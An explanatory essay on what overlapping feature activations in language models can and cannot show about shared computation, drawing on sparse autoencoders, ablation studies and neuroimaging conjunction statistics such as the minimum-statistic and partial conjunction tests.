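# What overlapping feature activations can and cannot show about shared computation in language models

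## Features, overlap and the argument for shared computation

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. It reads its input as tokens (words or pieces of words), and for each token it computes many thousands of internal numbers to predict the next token. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out from those numbers how a model arrives at its output. They often argue that if many of the internal parts active during task A are also active during task B, the model does both tasks in the same way. Neuroscientists have drawn the same inference from brain scans and spent about two decades debating when it holds.

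For example, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, gave Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, several tasks, two of them built from random words. In the copying task, a string of words occurs twice in the prompt, and the right answer is the word that followed it the first time. In the labelling task, the prompt sets up rules such as "produce and smell together mean find", and the model has to spot the trigger words among distractors and give the label. The researchers then looked for features, which are directions in a model's internal activity that seem to stand for one concept or function. Five features were active on nearly every copying prompt and nine on nearly every labelling prompt. They report an overlap of 0.40, which for lists of that size means four shared features. They take this and similar overlaps to point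 to a "compact shared component" behind in-context learning, the ability to learn a task from the prompt alone. They also write that overlap shows association, not causal contribution, and they went on to switch the features off.

Other claims of this kind are broader. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) found that subject–verb agreement ("the dogs bark"), determiner–noun agreement ("these dogs") and pronoun–antecedent agreement recruit overlapping units in seven open models. They take this to suggest "shared resources". *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 46 tasks and reports that tasks that rely on the same brain network in humans recruit substantially overlapping neurons in models.

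Looking for overlapping activations is reasonable. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes the field as driven by the hypothesis that generalisation arises from shared computation, meaning roughly that a model handles new cases by reusing mechanisms that worked on old ones. If so, shared computation should produce overlapping activations. But other things also produce overlap, so finding it does not establish that computation is shared.

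### The parts of a model

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. At every token position a transformer keeps a running list of numbers, the residual stream, and each layer adds something to it. Leaving out a rescaling step, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write layer ℓ as

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

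where *h* is the residual stream. The attention part consists of several attention heads that work side by side, and each head carries information from some token positions to others. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately. It expands the stream into a longer list of numbers, passes each of these through a simple nonlinear function, and projects the result back. The numbers in the longer list are the neurons. Since every part only adds, the stream after any layer is the token's starting vector plus everything that heads and MLPs have written so far. All tasks go through this one channel, whether or not they have anything else in common.

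Neurons are the obvious unit to count, but many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to unrelated kinds of input. Finding such a neuron active in two tasks is very little evidence that the tasks share computation. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) gave an influential example, a single neuron in a small model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. It remains unsettled how serious this problem is in general. Barez and colleagues cite newer work that finds the neurons in the wide inner layer of an MLP more interpretable as they stand.

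Bricken and colleagues turned to features instead, and extracted them with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that learns to rewrite the model's activity as a sum of a few features. It has two halves. The encoder turns an activation vector *h* into a long list *z* of feature activations, and the decoder tries to rebuild *h* from that list:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,h + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = b_{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_i z_i\, d_i$$

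ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The vector *d_i* is the direction of feature *i*, and *z_i* is how strongly that feature is active on this input. Training adjusts all the weights to make the following quantity small, on average over a very large number of activations:

$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

The left-hand term penalizes reconstruction error. The other term, the sparsity penalty, penalizes feature activity, weighted by λ, so that most features stay at zero on any given input. The dictionary is larger than the vector it describes (Bricken and colleagues mainly studied 4,096 features for a layer of 512 neurons), but only a few of its entries are active at a time. Some SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the *k* largest entries of *z*. The four features that copying and labelling share come from one of these "TopK" autoencoders, which has about 65,000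 features and is applied to the residual stream after layer 12.

Every overlap figure also depends on a rule for what counts as active. In Hoang and colleagues' study, a feature is active if *z_i* is above zero at the last token before the answer. The study lists a feature for a task if it is active on at least 90 per cent of all examples and on at least 90 per cent of the queries in at least 90 per cent of the prompt families. A prompt family is a group of prompts with the same template or the same rules.

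Heads and neurons are components of the model, whereas *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes features as "hypotheses about variables used by the model". Training an SAE from a different random initialization can produce different features.

A circuit is a subset of a model's parts and connections that work together and account for most of its performance on a task. Researchers can test whether a part matters by ablating it, which means setting its activity to zero or to an average value, and measuring what changes. When Hoang and colleagues zeroed all nine labelling features together, accuracy on prompts the model had previously got right fell from 100 to 18.4 per cent. Removing nine other features of similar frequency and strength left it at 93.6 per cent on average. For the five copying features, the corresponding figures were 65.1 and 95.7 per cent. These ablations removed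 every feature on each task's list, so they do not show how much the four features shared by both tasks contributed on their own.

An interchange intervention tests more precisely whether a unit carries a particular piece of information, by replacing the unit's activity on one input with its activity on another. Suppose the model is completing "The city of Paris is located in the country of", and the experimenter substitutes activity from the same sentence about Tokyo. If the model now answers "Japan" but still gives the right language for Paris when asked, the substituted activity carried information about the country but not the language.

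### Voxels and task contrasts

Functional MRI, the usual method for imaging a working brain, tracks changes in blood oxygen that follow nerve activity by a few seconds. It measures these changes in voxels, cubes of tissue typically a few millimetres wide that each contain hundreds of thousands of neurons. A voxel's raw signal means little by itself, so experimenters use task contrasts, in which they measure each voxel during a task and during a control condition and test the difference. Comparing faces with other objects picks out regions that respond to faces, and comparing sentences with lists of non-words picks out regions that respond to language.

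Kryvosheieva and colleagues applied this procedure to language models. For each of 67 grammatical phenomena, they fed in 1,000 pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. They used a t-test to compare the size of each unit's activation between the two kinds of sentence, and kept the top 1 per cent of units. Their units are single entries of the residual stream at each layer, taken without an SAE. An "active" unit here is one that responds more strongly to one condition than to the other, not one with a value above zero.

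### Overlap, co-activation and the Jaccard index

Feature activations can be laid out in a table with one row for each input, one column for each feature, and a tick wherever a feature is active. Two tasks overlap on a feature if its column has ticks among the inputs of both tasks. For example, French and English overlap on a "greeting" feature that is active on *bonjour* and on *hello*. Co-activation means that two different features have ticks in the same row, as when the greeting feature and a "French text" feature are both active on *bonjour*. Two features can each be active in both tasks without ever being active on the same input.

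Overlap and co-activation are easy to confuse because they appear side by side. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025), a study of the small model Llama 3.2 1B, reports both. It finds features that several languages share, which is overlap, and also finds that features specific to one language tend to fire together on text in that language, which is co-activation.

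The Jaccard index, also called intersection over union, is the usual measure of overlap between two sets:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

For the copying and labelling features, the index is 4 / (5 + 9 − 4) = 0.40. The index ranges from 0 to 1, but it can reach 1 only when the two lists are the same length. Even if all five copying features had recurred among the nine labelling features, it would have been 5/9, or about 0.56.

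Some papers instead divide the number of shared features by the length of one list. By that measure, the same four features make up 80 per cent of the copying list and 44 per cent of the labelling list. Kryvosheieva and colleagues also report shares of a list. They find that different categories of agreement have 15 to 23 per cent of their top units in common, compared with 6 to 8 per cent for agreement and other phenomena. For two lists of equal length, a share of 23 per cent corresponds to a Jaccard index of about 0.13, so it can't be compared directly with the Jaccard index of 0.40 for copying and labelling.

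### The argument in four premises

Written out, the argument from overlap to shared computation needs all of the following:

1. Activity: the unit is active in task A and in task B.
2. Identity: the unit is one and the same thing in both tasks.
3. Use: the model uses the unit's activity in both tasks.
4. Operation: the unit does the same work in both tasks.

An overlap count is evidence only about activity, and it does not always show that a feature is active in both tasks. A strong response in one task can make the average over both high even if the response in the other is weak. For this reason, brain imaging researchers who want to claim activity in both tasks test the smaller of the two effects, called the minimum statistic.

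Identity fails for the neuron that responds to both Korean text and HTTP requests if one task is in Korean and the other is about web servers. It can fail in the same way for a voxel that contains two separate populations of neurons.

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) discuss the gaps at use and operation in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*. They point out that an observer may be able to decode a variable from a network's activity even if the network doesn't use it. In human vision, for instance, many brain areas carry information about an object's category, but only some of them predict how people categorise it. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026), a study of spatial reasoning, hints at the same problem in models. It found that features were partly shared between languages when ranked by how often they were active, but much less so when ranked by estimated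 causal contribution.

Hu and colleagues also separate causal relevance from causal role. An ablation can show that a behaviour depends on a part without showing what the part does. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) makes this point about the type of attention head it studies. On average, 73 per cent of these heads were common to two ways of prompting for the same task, by instruction and by example. But the paper warns that a head reused across different tasks need not function the same way in each, and often produces distinct outputs. Its own case is stronger because the heads also give the same outputs under both kinds of prompt. A transfer test, which uses a part found in one task to perform the other, is a more demanding check.

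Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, offer a useful scale for such evidence. They grade claims about a single feature on six levels:

1. the activity encodes the feature at all;
2. a decoder of a stated type can read its value to a stated accuracy;
3. a method has recovered its direction;
4. a reconstruction from features can replace the original activity without changing the model's behaviour;
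5. intervening on the feature changes behaviour through the claimed pathway;
6. the account correctly predicts the results of changes it was not fitted to.

Use corresponds to level 5, and operation corresponds roughly to level 6. To support a claim that two tasks share a feature, the evidence must meet the claim's level in each task separately and also show that the feature is the same in both.

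Even if all four premises hold, they show only that the two tasks have a step in common. The claim that the model solves both in the same way is about the whole computation from prompt to answer, and it requires the common steps to account for most of that computation. In the Gemma example, six of the ten features are on only one of the two lists.

### What "shared" can mean

Much of the confusion comes from the word "shared", which people use for at least four different claims.

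| What is shared | What the claim says | Premises it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Location | The same unit is active in both tasks | Activity |
| Information | The unit's activity stands for the same thing in both | Activity, identity |
| Causal use | The model's output depends on the unit in both | Activity, use |
| Operation | The unit does the same work in both, and the output depends on it | All four |

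Evidence for one claim in the table does not necessarily establish the others. Causal use does not require identity, since a neuron that mixes two unrelated things may be necessary for both, and ablating it would then harm both tasks. Similarly, a decoder can extract information from activity that no later layer uses.

Papers sometimes go beyond overlap to argue that an operation is shared. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) starts from the overlap between neurons for arithmetic in symbols, in code and in word problems. It then tests whether the common neurons are necessary and sufficient for the answers, and then whether they implement the same heuristics in each format. These are the right kinds of evidence for a claim about a shared operation, whether or not the individual tests are convincing.

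### Three pairs of programs

Ordinary software makes it easier to see how these claims come apart, because there everyone can agree on what the parts do.

Suppose a chess program and a weather program write to the same display. The display lights up whenever either program runs, so they share a location. Unplugging it makes both programs useless to the user, so an ablation test comes out positive for both. But how the chess program finds its move has nothing to do with the forecast. The display does perform the same operation each time, since it paints the pixels it receives. This exposes a weakness in the operation premise, because whether two tasks share an operation depends on how the operation is described. "Paints pixels" applies in both cases but doesn't explain how either program gets its result. For a claim about how a model solves two tasks, the description has to be specific enough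 to explain something about the solution.

Models seem to contain parts like this. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) examined circuits for six tasks in Llama-3.2-3B and found 17 components common to all six, 14 of them whole MLP blocks. The paper calls such blocks "shared infrastructure", though it leaves open the possibility that the common core contains general-purpose machinery that actually serves many behaviours.

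A payroll program that sorts employees by name and a search engine that sorts pages by score could both call the same sorting routine at the same address in memory. All four premises would then hold. The data differ, but the work is the same, much as Hoang and colleagues imagine for "pointer-like" features, which support one operation on whatever values the prompt supplies. The argument from overlap gives a true conclusion here if it concludes only that both programs sort with this routine, not that payroll and web search work the same way. However, a log of which parts were in use would look the same for the sorting routine as for the display.

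In the final case, each program has its own copy of the routine, at a different address. The overlap drops to zero, and disabling one copy has no effect on the other program. But the two copies match line for line, so the programs share an operation without sharing any part. The four premises are therefore one way to establish a shared operation, but their failure does not rule one out. Finding the match would require comparing what the two copies do.

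Neural networks could plausibly contain duplicated machinery of this sort. Hu and colleagues cite work in which a circuit's algorithm stays fairly constant over training and across model sizes while the components that implement it change. *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure* (2026) provides a related case, though it involves shared structure rather than a shared operation. It matched water words such as *ice* and *snow* with temperatures in Celsius, two domains that the model relates. But among the 20 most active SAE features for each concept, matched pairs had a mean Jaccard index of 0.016, against 0.012 for unmatched pairs. Both values correspond to an average of less than one shared feature per pair, which is too little overlap to reveal the relation.

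### Where the comparison with the brain is weak

Much of the vocabulary and caution here comes from brain imaging, but measuring a model is very different from measuring a brain. Sharkey and colleagues write that models allow "a level of access and control" that biological systems do not. A researcher with the weights can record every activation at every layer and token, while a scanner returns an average over a cube of tissue and several seconds. The same input gives the same activations again, apart from small numerical differences, so statistics on a model deal mostly with variation between prompts and hardly at all with measurement noise. A researcher can also change any activation, rerun the identical input, and then undo the change, which nobody can do with a volunteer in a scanner.

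*Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) notes that common activation of large brain regions "has long been compatible with both shared and distinct computations". Brain imaging researchers often couldn't run the experiment that would resolve this ambiguity. With an open model, that experiment usually takes just some computing time, so researchers have less excuse for stopping at a count of overlapping features.

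Brain imaging has one advantage here, because a voxel is the same piece of tissue in both tasks, barring head movement and imperfect alignment. A learned feature depends on the SAE that produced it, and so the measured overlap can change with the choice of SAE. When Hoang and colleagues replaced the TopK SAE with one that used an ordinary sparsity penalty, on the same model and tasks, the largest overlap between any two of their four in-context tasks was 0.13.

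Being able to intervene freely does not make the results easy to interpret. Hu and colleagues recount that suddenly silencing one brain region in zebra finches stops their song at once, whereas permanently damaging it causes a deficit from which the birds recover. The sudden silencing also disrupts downstream circuits, so its effect overstates what the region itself contributes. Removing an attention head from a transformer can instead understate the head's contribution, because later components partly compensate for the loss, to a degree that varies between inputs. A small drop in accuracy may then mean either that the head did little or that other components compensated for it.

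## Active in both tasks, conjunction and the minimum statistic

Even the first premise, that a unit is active in both task A and task B, is easy to get wrong. Activity varies from prompt to prompt, and in a brain also from scan to scan, so a researcher needs a statistical test to call a unit active in even one task. How to combine two such tests into one claim about both tasks is not obvious, and for several years brain imaging researchers used a test that supported a weaker claim than the one they made.

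### Cognitive conjunction

Many early imaging experiments relied on cognitive subtraction, which compares brain activity during two tasks meant to differ only in the mental process of interest. Control tasks that match in every other respect are hard to find. The method also assumes "pure insertion", the idea that adding a process to a task leaves the task's other processes unchanged.

Price and Friston (1997), in *Cognitive Conjunction*, proposed using several pairs of tasks. The tasks in a pair can differ in several ways, as long as the process of interest is the only difference common to all pairs. The experimenter then looks for areas active in every pair. They demonstrated this with phonological retrieval, which is finding the sounds of a word. People named words, objects, letters or colours, and all four kinds of naming activated the same parts of the left temporal and frontal lobes,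 the left thalamus and the cerebellum.

Their criterion for "active in every pair" had two parts. The average effect over the pairs had to be significant, and the effects in the different pairs could not differ significantly from each other. In statistical terms, this is a main effect without an interaction. The second part makes sense because, if one process causes the effect in all the pairs, the effect should be about the same size in each. In *Subtractions, conjunctions, and interactions in experimental design of activation studies*, Price, Moore and Friston (1997) treated conjunctions as showing what tasks have in common and interactions as showing what is specific to one of them.

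But the criterion can wrongly include or exclude a voxel. Suppose we measure effects in standard errors, so that a value of about 2 is significant. A voxel with an effect of 3 in task A and 0.5 in task B has a significant average (2.5 when the two are combined) and no significant difference (1.8), so it passes despite little evidence of an effect in B. A voxel with effects of 8 and 4 is clearly active in both tasks, but it fails because the difference is significant (2.8). Noisy data also make the no-difference condition easier to meet, because they make differences harder to detect.

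### The minimum-statistic test

The next version did not require equal effects. *Multisubject fMRI Studies and Conjunction Analyses* (Price, Friston and colleagues, 1999) proposed a conjunction across subjects rather than tasks. Imaging studies often scanned only a few people, and the most sensitive analyses supported conclusions about those people alone. From the conjunction, a researcher could infer that "every subject studied activated" and that at least a certain proportion of the population would have shown the effect. Researchers can apply the same test across tasks.

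For each voxel, the researcher computes a test statistic in every task and keeps the smallest. If the smallest is large, then so are all the others. It is easier to see how large it has to be by using p-values. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as strong as the observed one if there is no effect, so the smallest statistic goes with the largest p-value. If no task has an effect and the tests are independent, each p-value is below a threshold *c* with probability *c*, and all *k* of them are below it with probability *c* to the power *k*. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the rule for declaring a conjunction:

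$$p_{\max} < 0.05^{1/k}$$

The threshold is 0.224 for two tasks, 0.368 for three and 0.741 for ten, so each result can be weaker when there are more tasks. This is reasonable because ten independent tests would rarely all lean the same way by chance. However, passing the threshold is evidence only that at least one task has an effect.

### The objection

Nichols, Brett and colleagues (2005), in *Valid Conjunction Inference with the Minimum Statistic*, pointed out that this is the wrong hypothesis to reject, because rejecting it establishes an effect in at least one task, whereas a conjunction means an effect in all of them. In a survey of recent imaging studies, they found that researchers very often misread the test as evidence for "A and B". The mistake was easy to make because the test was built into two versions of SPM, a widely used program for analysing brain images.

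Winkler, Webster and colleagues (2016), in *Non‐parametric combination and related permutation tests for neuroimaging*, set out the difference formally. Let *H_i* be the hypothesis that there is no effect in task *i*. The two null hypotheses are

$$H_{\text{global}} = H_1 \cap H_2 \cap \dots \cap H_k, \qquad H_{\text{conj}} = H_1 \cup H_2 \cup \dots \cup H_k$$

The global null holds if every *H_i* is true, and the conjunction null holds if at least one is. With two tasks, A and B, the global null holds only when neither task has an effect. The conjunction null also holds when only A or only B has one. To claim that a unit is active in both tasks, a researcher has to rule out all three cases.

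The valid test uses the same statistic with a different threshold:

$$p_{\max} < 0.05$$

The effect has to be significant in each task separately. Nichols and colleagues note that this is the same as thresholding each task's image in the usual way and keeping the voxels that survive in all of them.

Suppose a feature has a p-value of 0.001 in task A and 0.20 in task B. Under the 1999 rule, the p-value for the conjunction is 0.20 squared, or 0.04, so the feature passes. Under the valid rule, the p-value is 0.20, so it fails. Most researchers would not call a feature active in task B at p = 0.20, and a strong result in task A is no reason to do so.

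If the effect in A is so strong that its p-value is always tiny, and there is no effect in B, the result of the 1999 test depends entirely on whether the p-value for B is below 0.224, which happens 22 per cent of the time. So a researcher who thinks the error rate is 5 per cent will wrongly declare more than a fifth of such features active in both tasks. With ten tasks, nine with very strong effects and one with none, the error rate is 74 per cent.

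The 1999 test also assumes that the tasks' results are independent, because it multiplies their probabilities. Experiments often violate this assumption by comparing both tasks with the same control condition. If activity in the control condition happens to be low, both tasks will look active. When the three conditions are measured with equal noise, the two comparisons have a correlation of 0.5, and the 1999 test gives a positive result about 10 per cent of the time even if neither task has an effect. The valid test does not assume independence.

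The following figures are for two independent tests. A moderate effect here is one that a single test at the 0.05 level detects 80 per cent of the time.

| Actual effects | Units that pass the 1999 test | Units that pass the valid test |
|---|---|---|
| None in either task | 5% | 0.25% |
| Very strong in A, none in B | 22% | 5% |
| Moderate in both | 92% | 64% |

The bottom row shows that the valid test misses more than a third of the units that are active in both tasks. With ten tasks and moderate effects in all of them, it would miss almost 90 per cent. When there is no effect in any task, its false positive rate is also far below the nominal 5 per cent. But relaxing the threshold would push the error rate above 5 per cent in other cases, because the test already errs exactly 5 per cent of the time when one effect is missing and the other is very strong.

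### How many effects are enough?

Some of the developers of the older methods replied to the critique in the same issue of *NeuroImage*. In *Conjunction revisited*, Friston, Penny and Glaser (2005) accepted that the 1999 test does not control false positives for the claim that all effects are present, and that the proposed replacement was valid. But they called the replacement "very conservative", particularly when a researcher tests many voxels at once, and argued that researchers generally don't need to show an effect in every task.

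Friston and colleagues' argument depends on what the experimenter wants to know. They call comparisons congruent when they test the same treatment several times, and hold that an effect in at least one of them is enough. In cognitive conjunction the comparisons are incongruent, because each task pair brings in differences of its own. The experimenter therefore has to show that the effect doesn't come from one of these unwanted differences. If *c* of the comparisons share an unwanted difference, an effect in more than *c* of them is enough, because that difference cannot explain them all.

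Take the four naming tasks, and suppose that the comparisons for words and for letters both involve seeing letter shapes, which their control tasks do not. An area that responds to letter shapes could then produce two effects, but not three. If at least three comparisons show an effect, something else must be responsible for one of them, and by design the only other candidate is the process of finding a name. The experimenter doesn't need the fourth effect. Winkler and colleagues give the p-value for this more general test, for an effect in at least *u* of *k* tasks:

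$$p = p_{\max}^{\,k-u+1}$$

Setting *u* to 1 reproduces the 1999 test, and setting it to *k* gives the valid test for all tasks. The largest p-value has to be below 0.224 to show three effects out of four, and below 0.05 to show all four.

This argument works for a well-designed brain experiment but helps much less with features. Friston and colleagues assume that the experimenter knows which process the task pairs share and wants to find out where it takes place. Someone who compares features across two tasks can't assume a shared process, because they usually want to find out whether there is one. And with only two tasks, the approach still requires an effect in both, because a single unwanted difference in one of the comparisons makes *c* equal to 1, and the effect must then appear in more than one task.

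In *Functionally aberrant electrophysiological cortical connectivities in first episode medication-naive schizophrenics* (2014), Lehmann, Faber and colleagues compared electrical activity in three small groups of patients with that of healthy controls. They cited Nichols and colleagues but still applied the 1999 rule, with its threshold of 0.368 for three tests, and reported six connections between brain regions as abnormal in all three groups. These connections had a conjunction p-value below 0.001. They equated this with a largest single p-value of 0.00001, but the cube-root rule gives only 0.1. A rough calculation from the published means and standard deviations suggests that each of the six connections misses p < 0.05 in at least one group.

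The 1997 criterion also remained in use. *Locating neural transfer effects of n-back training on the central executive*, a 2020 study of memory training, labels its analysis "conjunction null" but describes it as keeping voxels with main effects and no interaction. Readers therefore can't tell from the word "conjunction" in a methods section which hypothesis the researchers rejected.

### Partial conjunction

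Claims about many tasks often don't cover all of them. For example, a researcher might want to show that a feature is active in most of ten tasks, but a test for all ten would fail if a single result were weak. In 2008 the statisticians Yoav Benjamini and Ruth Heller developed a general method for such claims, called partial conjunction testing. Its null hypothesis is that fewer than *u* of the *k* effects are present, so rejecting it lets a researcher conclude that at least *u* are present.

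The method sets aside the *u* − 1 smallest p-values and tests whether the rest are jointly too small to be due to chance. If fewer than *u* tasks have an effect, at least *k* − *u* + 1 have none, and the remaining p-values are at least as large as the ones from those tasks. A significant combined result therefore rejects the null hypothesis that fewer than *u* tasks have an effect. Friston and colleagues' test uses only the largest p-value, whereas Benjamini and Heller allow other ways of combining the remaining ones.

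This can make a considerable difference. Suppose a feature has p-values of 0.001, 0.002, 0.004, 0.01 and 0.40 in five tasks. It fails the test for all five. To test for at least four, we set aside the three smallest values and combine 0.01 and 0.40. Fisher's method, a standard way of combining independent p-values, gives

$$p = q\,(1 - \ln q) \approx 0.026, \qquad q = 0.01 \times 0.40 = 0.004$$

So the feature is active in at least four of the five tasks. For the same claim, the formula based on the largest p-value gives 0.40 squared, or 0.16. The strongest claim that formula supports is an effect in at least two tasks. Neither result identifies which tasks show the effect, so to name them the researcher has to go back to the individual tests and correct for the number of tests.

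Dey, Vesely and Dickhaus (2025), in *Partial Conjunction Analysis in Neuroimaging*, test every value of *u* for each voxel instead of choosing one in advance. They report the largest value the data support, which is a lower bound on the number of subjects in whom the voxel is active. They explain that the standard versions have low power because a voxel that is inactive in everyone has much larger partial conjunction p-values than ordinary p-values would be, just as the valid test passes only 0.25 per cent of units when neither task has an effect. Two of the three methods they compare first filter out voxels with large p-values, which leaves fewer tests to correct for. No method was best throughout. In simulations, the filtering method CoFilter did well when the claim concerned few subjects, while an older method without this filter tended to do better when it concerned many.

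*Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing* (2017) tests claims that one algorithm beats another on several datasets by putting a lower bound on the number of datasets where it wins. The paper notes that rejecting the global null shows only that the algorithm wins on at least one. This method would suit features at least as well, and a bound like "active in at least seven of ten tasks" would be more informative than a list of features that passed in all ten.

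### What counts as active in a model

A conjunction test combines the results from individual tasks, so its outcome depends on what "active" means in each task. Studies of language models use several definitions, and a feature can meet one but not another.

One measure is the firing rate, the share of prompts on which a feature's activation is above zero. The 90 per cent rule for the copying and labelling features used this measure. Since the rule applies to each task separately, it has the right logical form for a claim about both. But it has no control condition, so a feature that is active on nearly all text would pass for any two tasks. If the measure is mean activation instead, a few extreme values can dominate it. A feature with an activation of 50 on two prompts out of a hundred and zero on the rest has the same mean as one with an activation of 1 on every prompt.

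Other studies contrast tasks and select the units with the highest t-statistics. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (2025) describes a procedure that first averages each unit's activity over the tokens of a prompt, which favours steady activity. A feature that is active at only one decisive token, such as the last one before the answer, can almost disappear in the average over a long prompt.

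A top 1 per cent rule returns 1 per cent of the units even if none responds to the task, so it does not test whether the selected units respond. Whether a unit is selected also depends on how strongly the others respond. Kryvosheieva and colleagues compared cut-offs for the units that responded to grammar. The overlap between types of agreement looked similar with the top 0.5 per cent of units and the top 1 per cent. Ablating the top 0.5 per cent reduced performance on the grammar test by 5.3 per cent on average, compared with 1.0 per cent for the same number of random units. For the top 5 per cent, the reductions were 15.2 and 12.7 per cent. Being in the top 5 per cent is therefore much weaker evidence than being in the top 0.5 per cent that grammar depends on that unit in particular.

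Model researchers can usually reduce the problem of low power by running more prompts, which is much cheaper than scanning more people. But with more prompts, even very small effects become statistically significant. If the average difference between task and control is a tenth of its standard deviation across prompt pairs, it amounts to 3.2 standard errors with 1,000 pairs and 10 with 10,000. With enough prompts, a large share of a model's units might pass the conjunction test for almost any two tasks. A sensible remedy is to decide in advance how large an effect has to be to matter, and to test whether the effect exceeds that size in each task. Varying the prompts also helps, since a thousand prompts from five templates provide little evidence about how the model responds to other templates.

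### Correcting for thousands of features

An SAE may have tens of thousands of features, so testing all of them produces many false positives. Suppose that 2,000 of 65,000 features respond only in task A and the rest respond in neither task, so that none is active in both. If the tests are independent and the effects in A are very strong, the 1999 rule would still produce about 3,600 false positives. The valid rule at an uncorrected level of 0.05 would produce about 260.

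The simplest correction, the Bonferroni method, divides 0.05 by the number of features, which gives a threshold of about 0.0000008. The researcher applies this threshold to each task and keeps the features that pass in both. The valid test also works with corrected thresholds and needs no further correction for the number of tasks.

Many researchers prefer to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the results they report. Correcting each task's list and then intersecting the two does not guarantee that rate for the features they share. Suppose each list contains 1,000 features, of which 50 are false positives, and the lists have 80 features in common. In the worst case, all 50 false positives from one list are among those 80, so most of the supposedly shared features are not shared. It is safer to take each feature's largest p-value across the two tasks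 and then correct those values, much as Dey and colleagues do with partial conjunctions.

Testing whether two sets of features overlap more than they would by chance requires a different comparison, because a conjunction test concerns one feature at a time.

### Why pooling the tasks repeats the old error

Pooling the prompts from both tasks and testing each feature once takes less work, but it tests the average effect, which can be large even when the feature responds strongly in only one task. In the earlier example, where the p-values were 0.001 and 0.20, averaging the test statistics gives a combined p-value of 0.003. The feature now looks even more convincing than it did under the 1999 rule, although the evidence for task B hasn't changed.

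The program described in *Image-Based Meta- and Mega-Analysis (IBMMA)* (Steele, Morey and colleagues, 2025) offers a "lenient" form of conjunction that averages test statistics, so it can select voxels that are not significant in every input. This is a reasonable way to look for effects that are consistent overall, but it can't show that an effect is present in each input.

*On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) uses both approaches on language models. The study looks for units involved in theory of mind, meaning reasoning about what other people believe, and in pragmatic reasoning, meaning working out what a speaker intends beyond the literal words. Its "simple" method pools all the target prompts and all the control prompts and computes one t-statistic per unit. The other method follows Nichols and colleagues. It compares every target condition with every control condition and gives each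 unit its lowest score:

$$m_i = \min_{j,k}\; \mathcal{T}\big(i,\, S_T^{(j)},\, S_C^{(k)}\big)$$

Here 𝒯 is the t-statistic for unit *i*, *S_T* and *S_C* are the sets of target and control prompts, and *j* and *k* index the conditions. A unit that responds strongly to stories about false beliefs but not to the other target conditions could pass the first method but would fail the second. Many of the comparisons reuse the same prompts, so they are not independent, but the valid test doesn't require independence.

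The same problem can occur within a single task, because a feature that responds to only one template can pass a test on the average over all templates. The prompt-family rule in the study of copying and labelling guards against this.

### What a failed test means

A feature that fails the valid test may still be active in both tasks. Suppose 100 features are active in both tasks, and a test detects each of them half the time in each task, independently. On average, 25 features will pass in both tasks, 50 will pass in only one, and 25 will pass in neither. The Jaccard index between the lists of features detected in each task will be about 0.33, although the true sets are identical. Someone who treated undetected features as inactive would conclude that most of the detected features are specific to one task.

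To show that a feature is specific to task A, a researcher has to test the difference between the tasks, which is the interaction that Price, Moore and Friston assigned to this purpose. For the feature with p-values of 0.001 and 0.20, the difference has a p-value of about 0.11 if the effects are equally precise. So the data don't establish either that the feature is active in both tasks or that it responds differently in the two. More prompts might resolve this. To claim that a feature is inactive in B, the researcher also has to show that any effect there is too small to matter. Even if the feature is inactive in B, that does not show that the tasks use separate processes, as the duplicated sorting routine illustrated.

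### What a passed test supports

If a feature passes the test in both tasks, with suitable controls and correction, the researcher can say it is active in both, in the chosen sense of "active". This establishes only the first of the four premises.

*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) shows that even units on both lists for causal reasons may not account for a model's behavior. The study searched for sets of attention heads whose removal makes a model's answers resemble the speech of people with a particular type of aphasia, a language impairment caused by brain damage. It ran separate searches for two speaking tasks, one about the story of Cinderella and one about making a sandwich. Across the models compared, the sets for the two tasks shared 76 heads, and the overlap was well above chance in most comparisons. But removing only the shared heads did not reproduce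 the impairment.

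## How much overlap to expect without shared computation

Two tasks nearly always activate some of the same features, so an overlap count means little until we know how large it would be if the tasks shared no computation. Some features are active in both tasks by coincidence. Others are active on almost any text, or respond to a prompt format or type of answer that both tasks use. The overlap also changes when a threshold counts many more features as active in one task than in the other.

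### Overlap between random sets

Suppose a researcher picks *a* features for task A and *b* features for task B at random from the same *N* available features. Each feature on A's list then has a probability of *b*/*N* of being on B's list too. Adding this up over the *a* features on A's list gives the expected number of shared features, and dividing by the size of the union gives the approximate Jaccard index:

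$$E\,|A \cap B| = \frac{ab}{N}, \qquad J \approx \frac{ab/N}{a + b - ab/N}$$

For two lists of the same length *k*, the index simplifies to *k*/(2*N* − *k*), which *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses as the chance level for SAE features.

The result depends heavily on *N*. An SAE may have 16,384 features, but many of them may never be active on the kind of text in the experiment. For two random lists of 500 features, the formula gives:

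| Features available | Expected number shared | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 15 | 0.015 |
| 4,096 | 61 | 0.065 |
| 1,000 | 250 | 0.33 |
| 600 | 417 | 0.71 |

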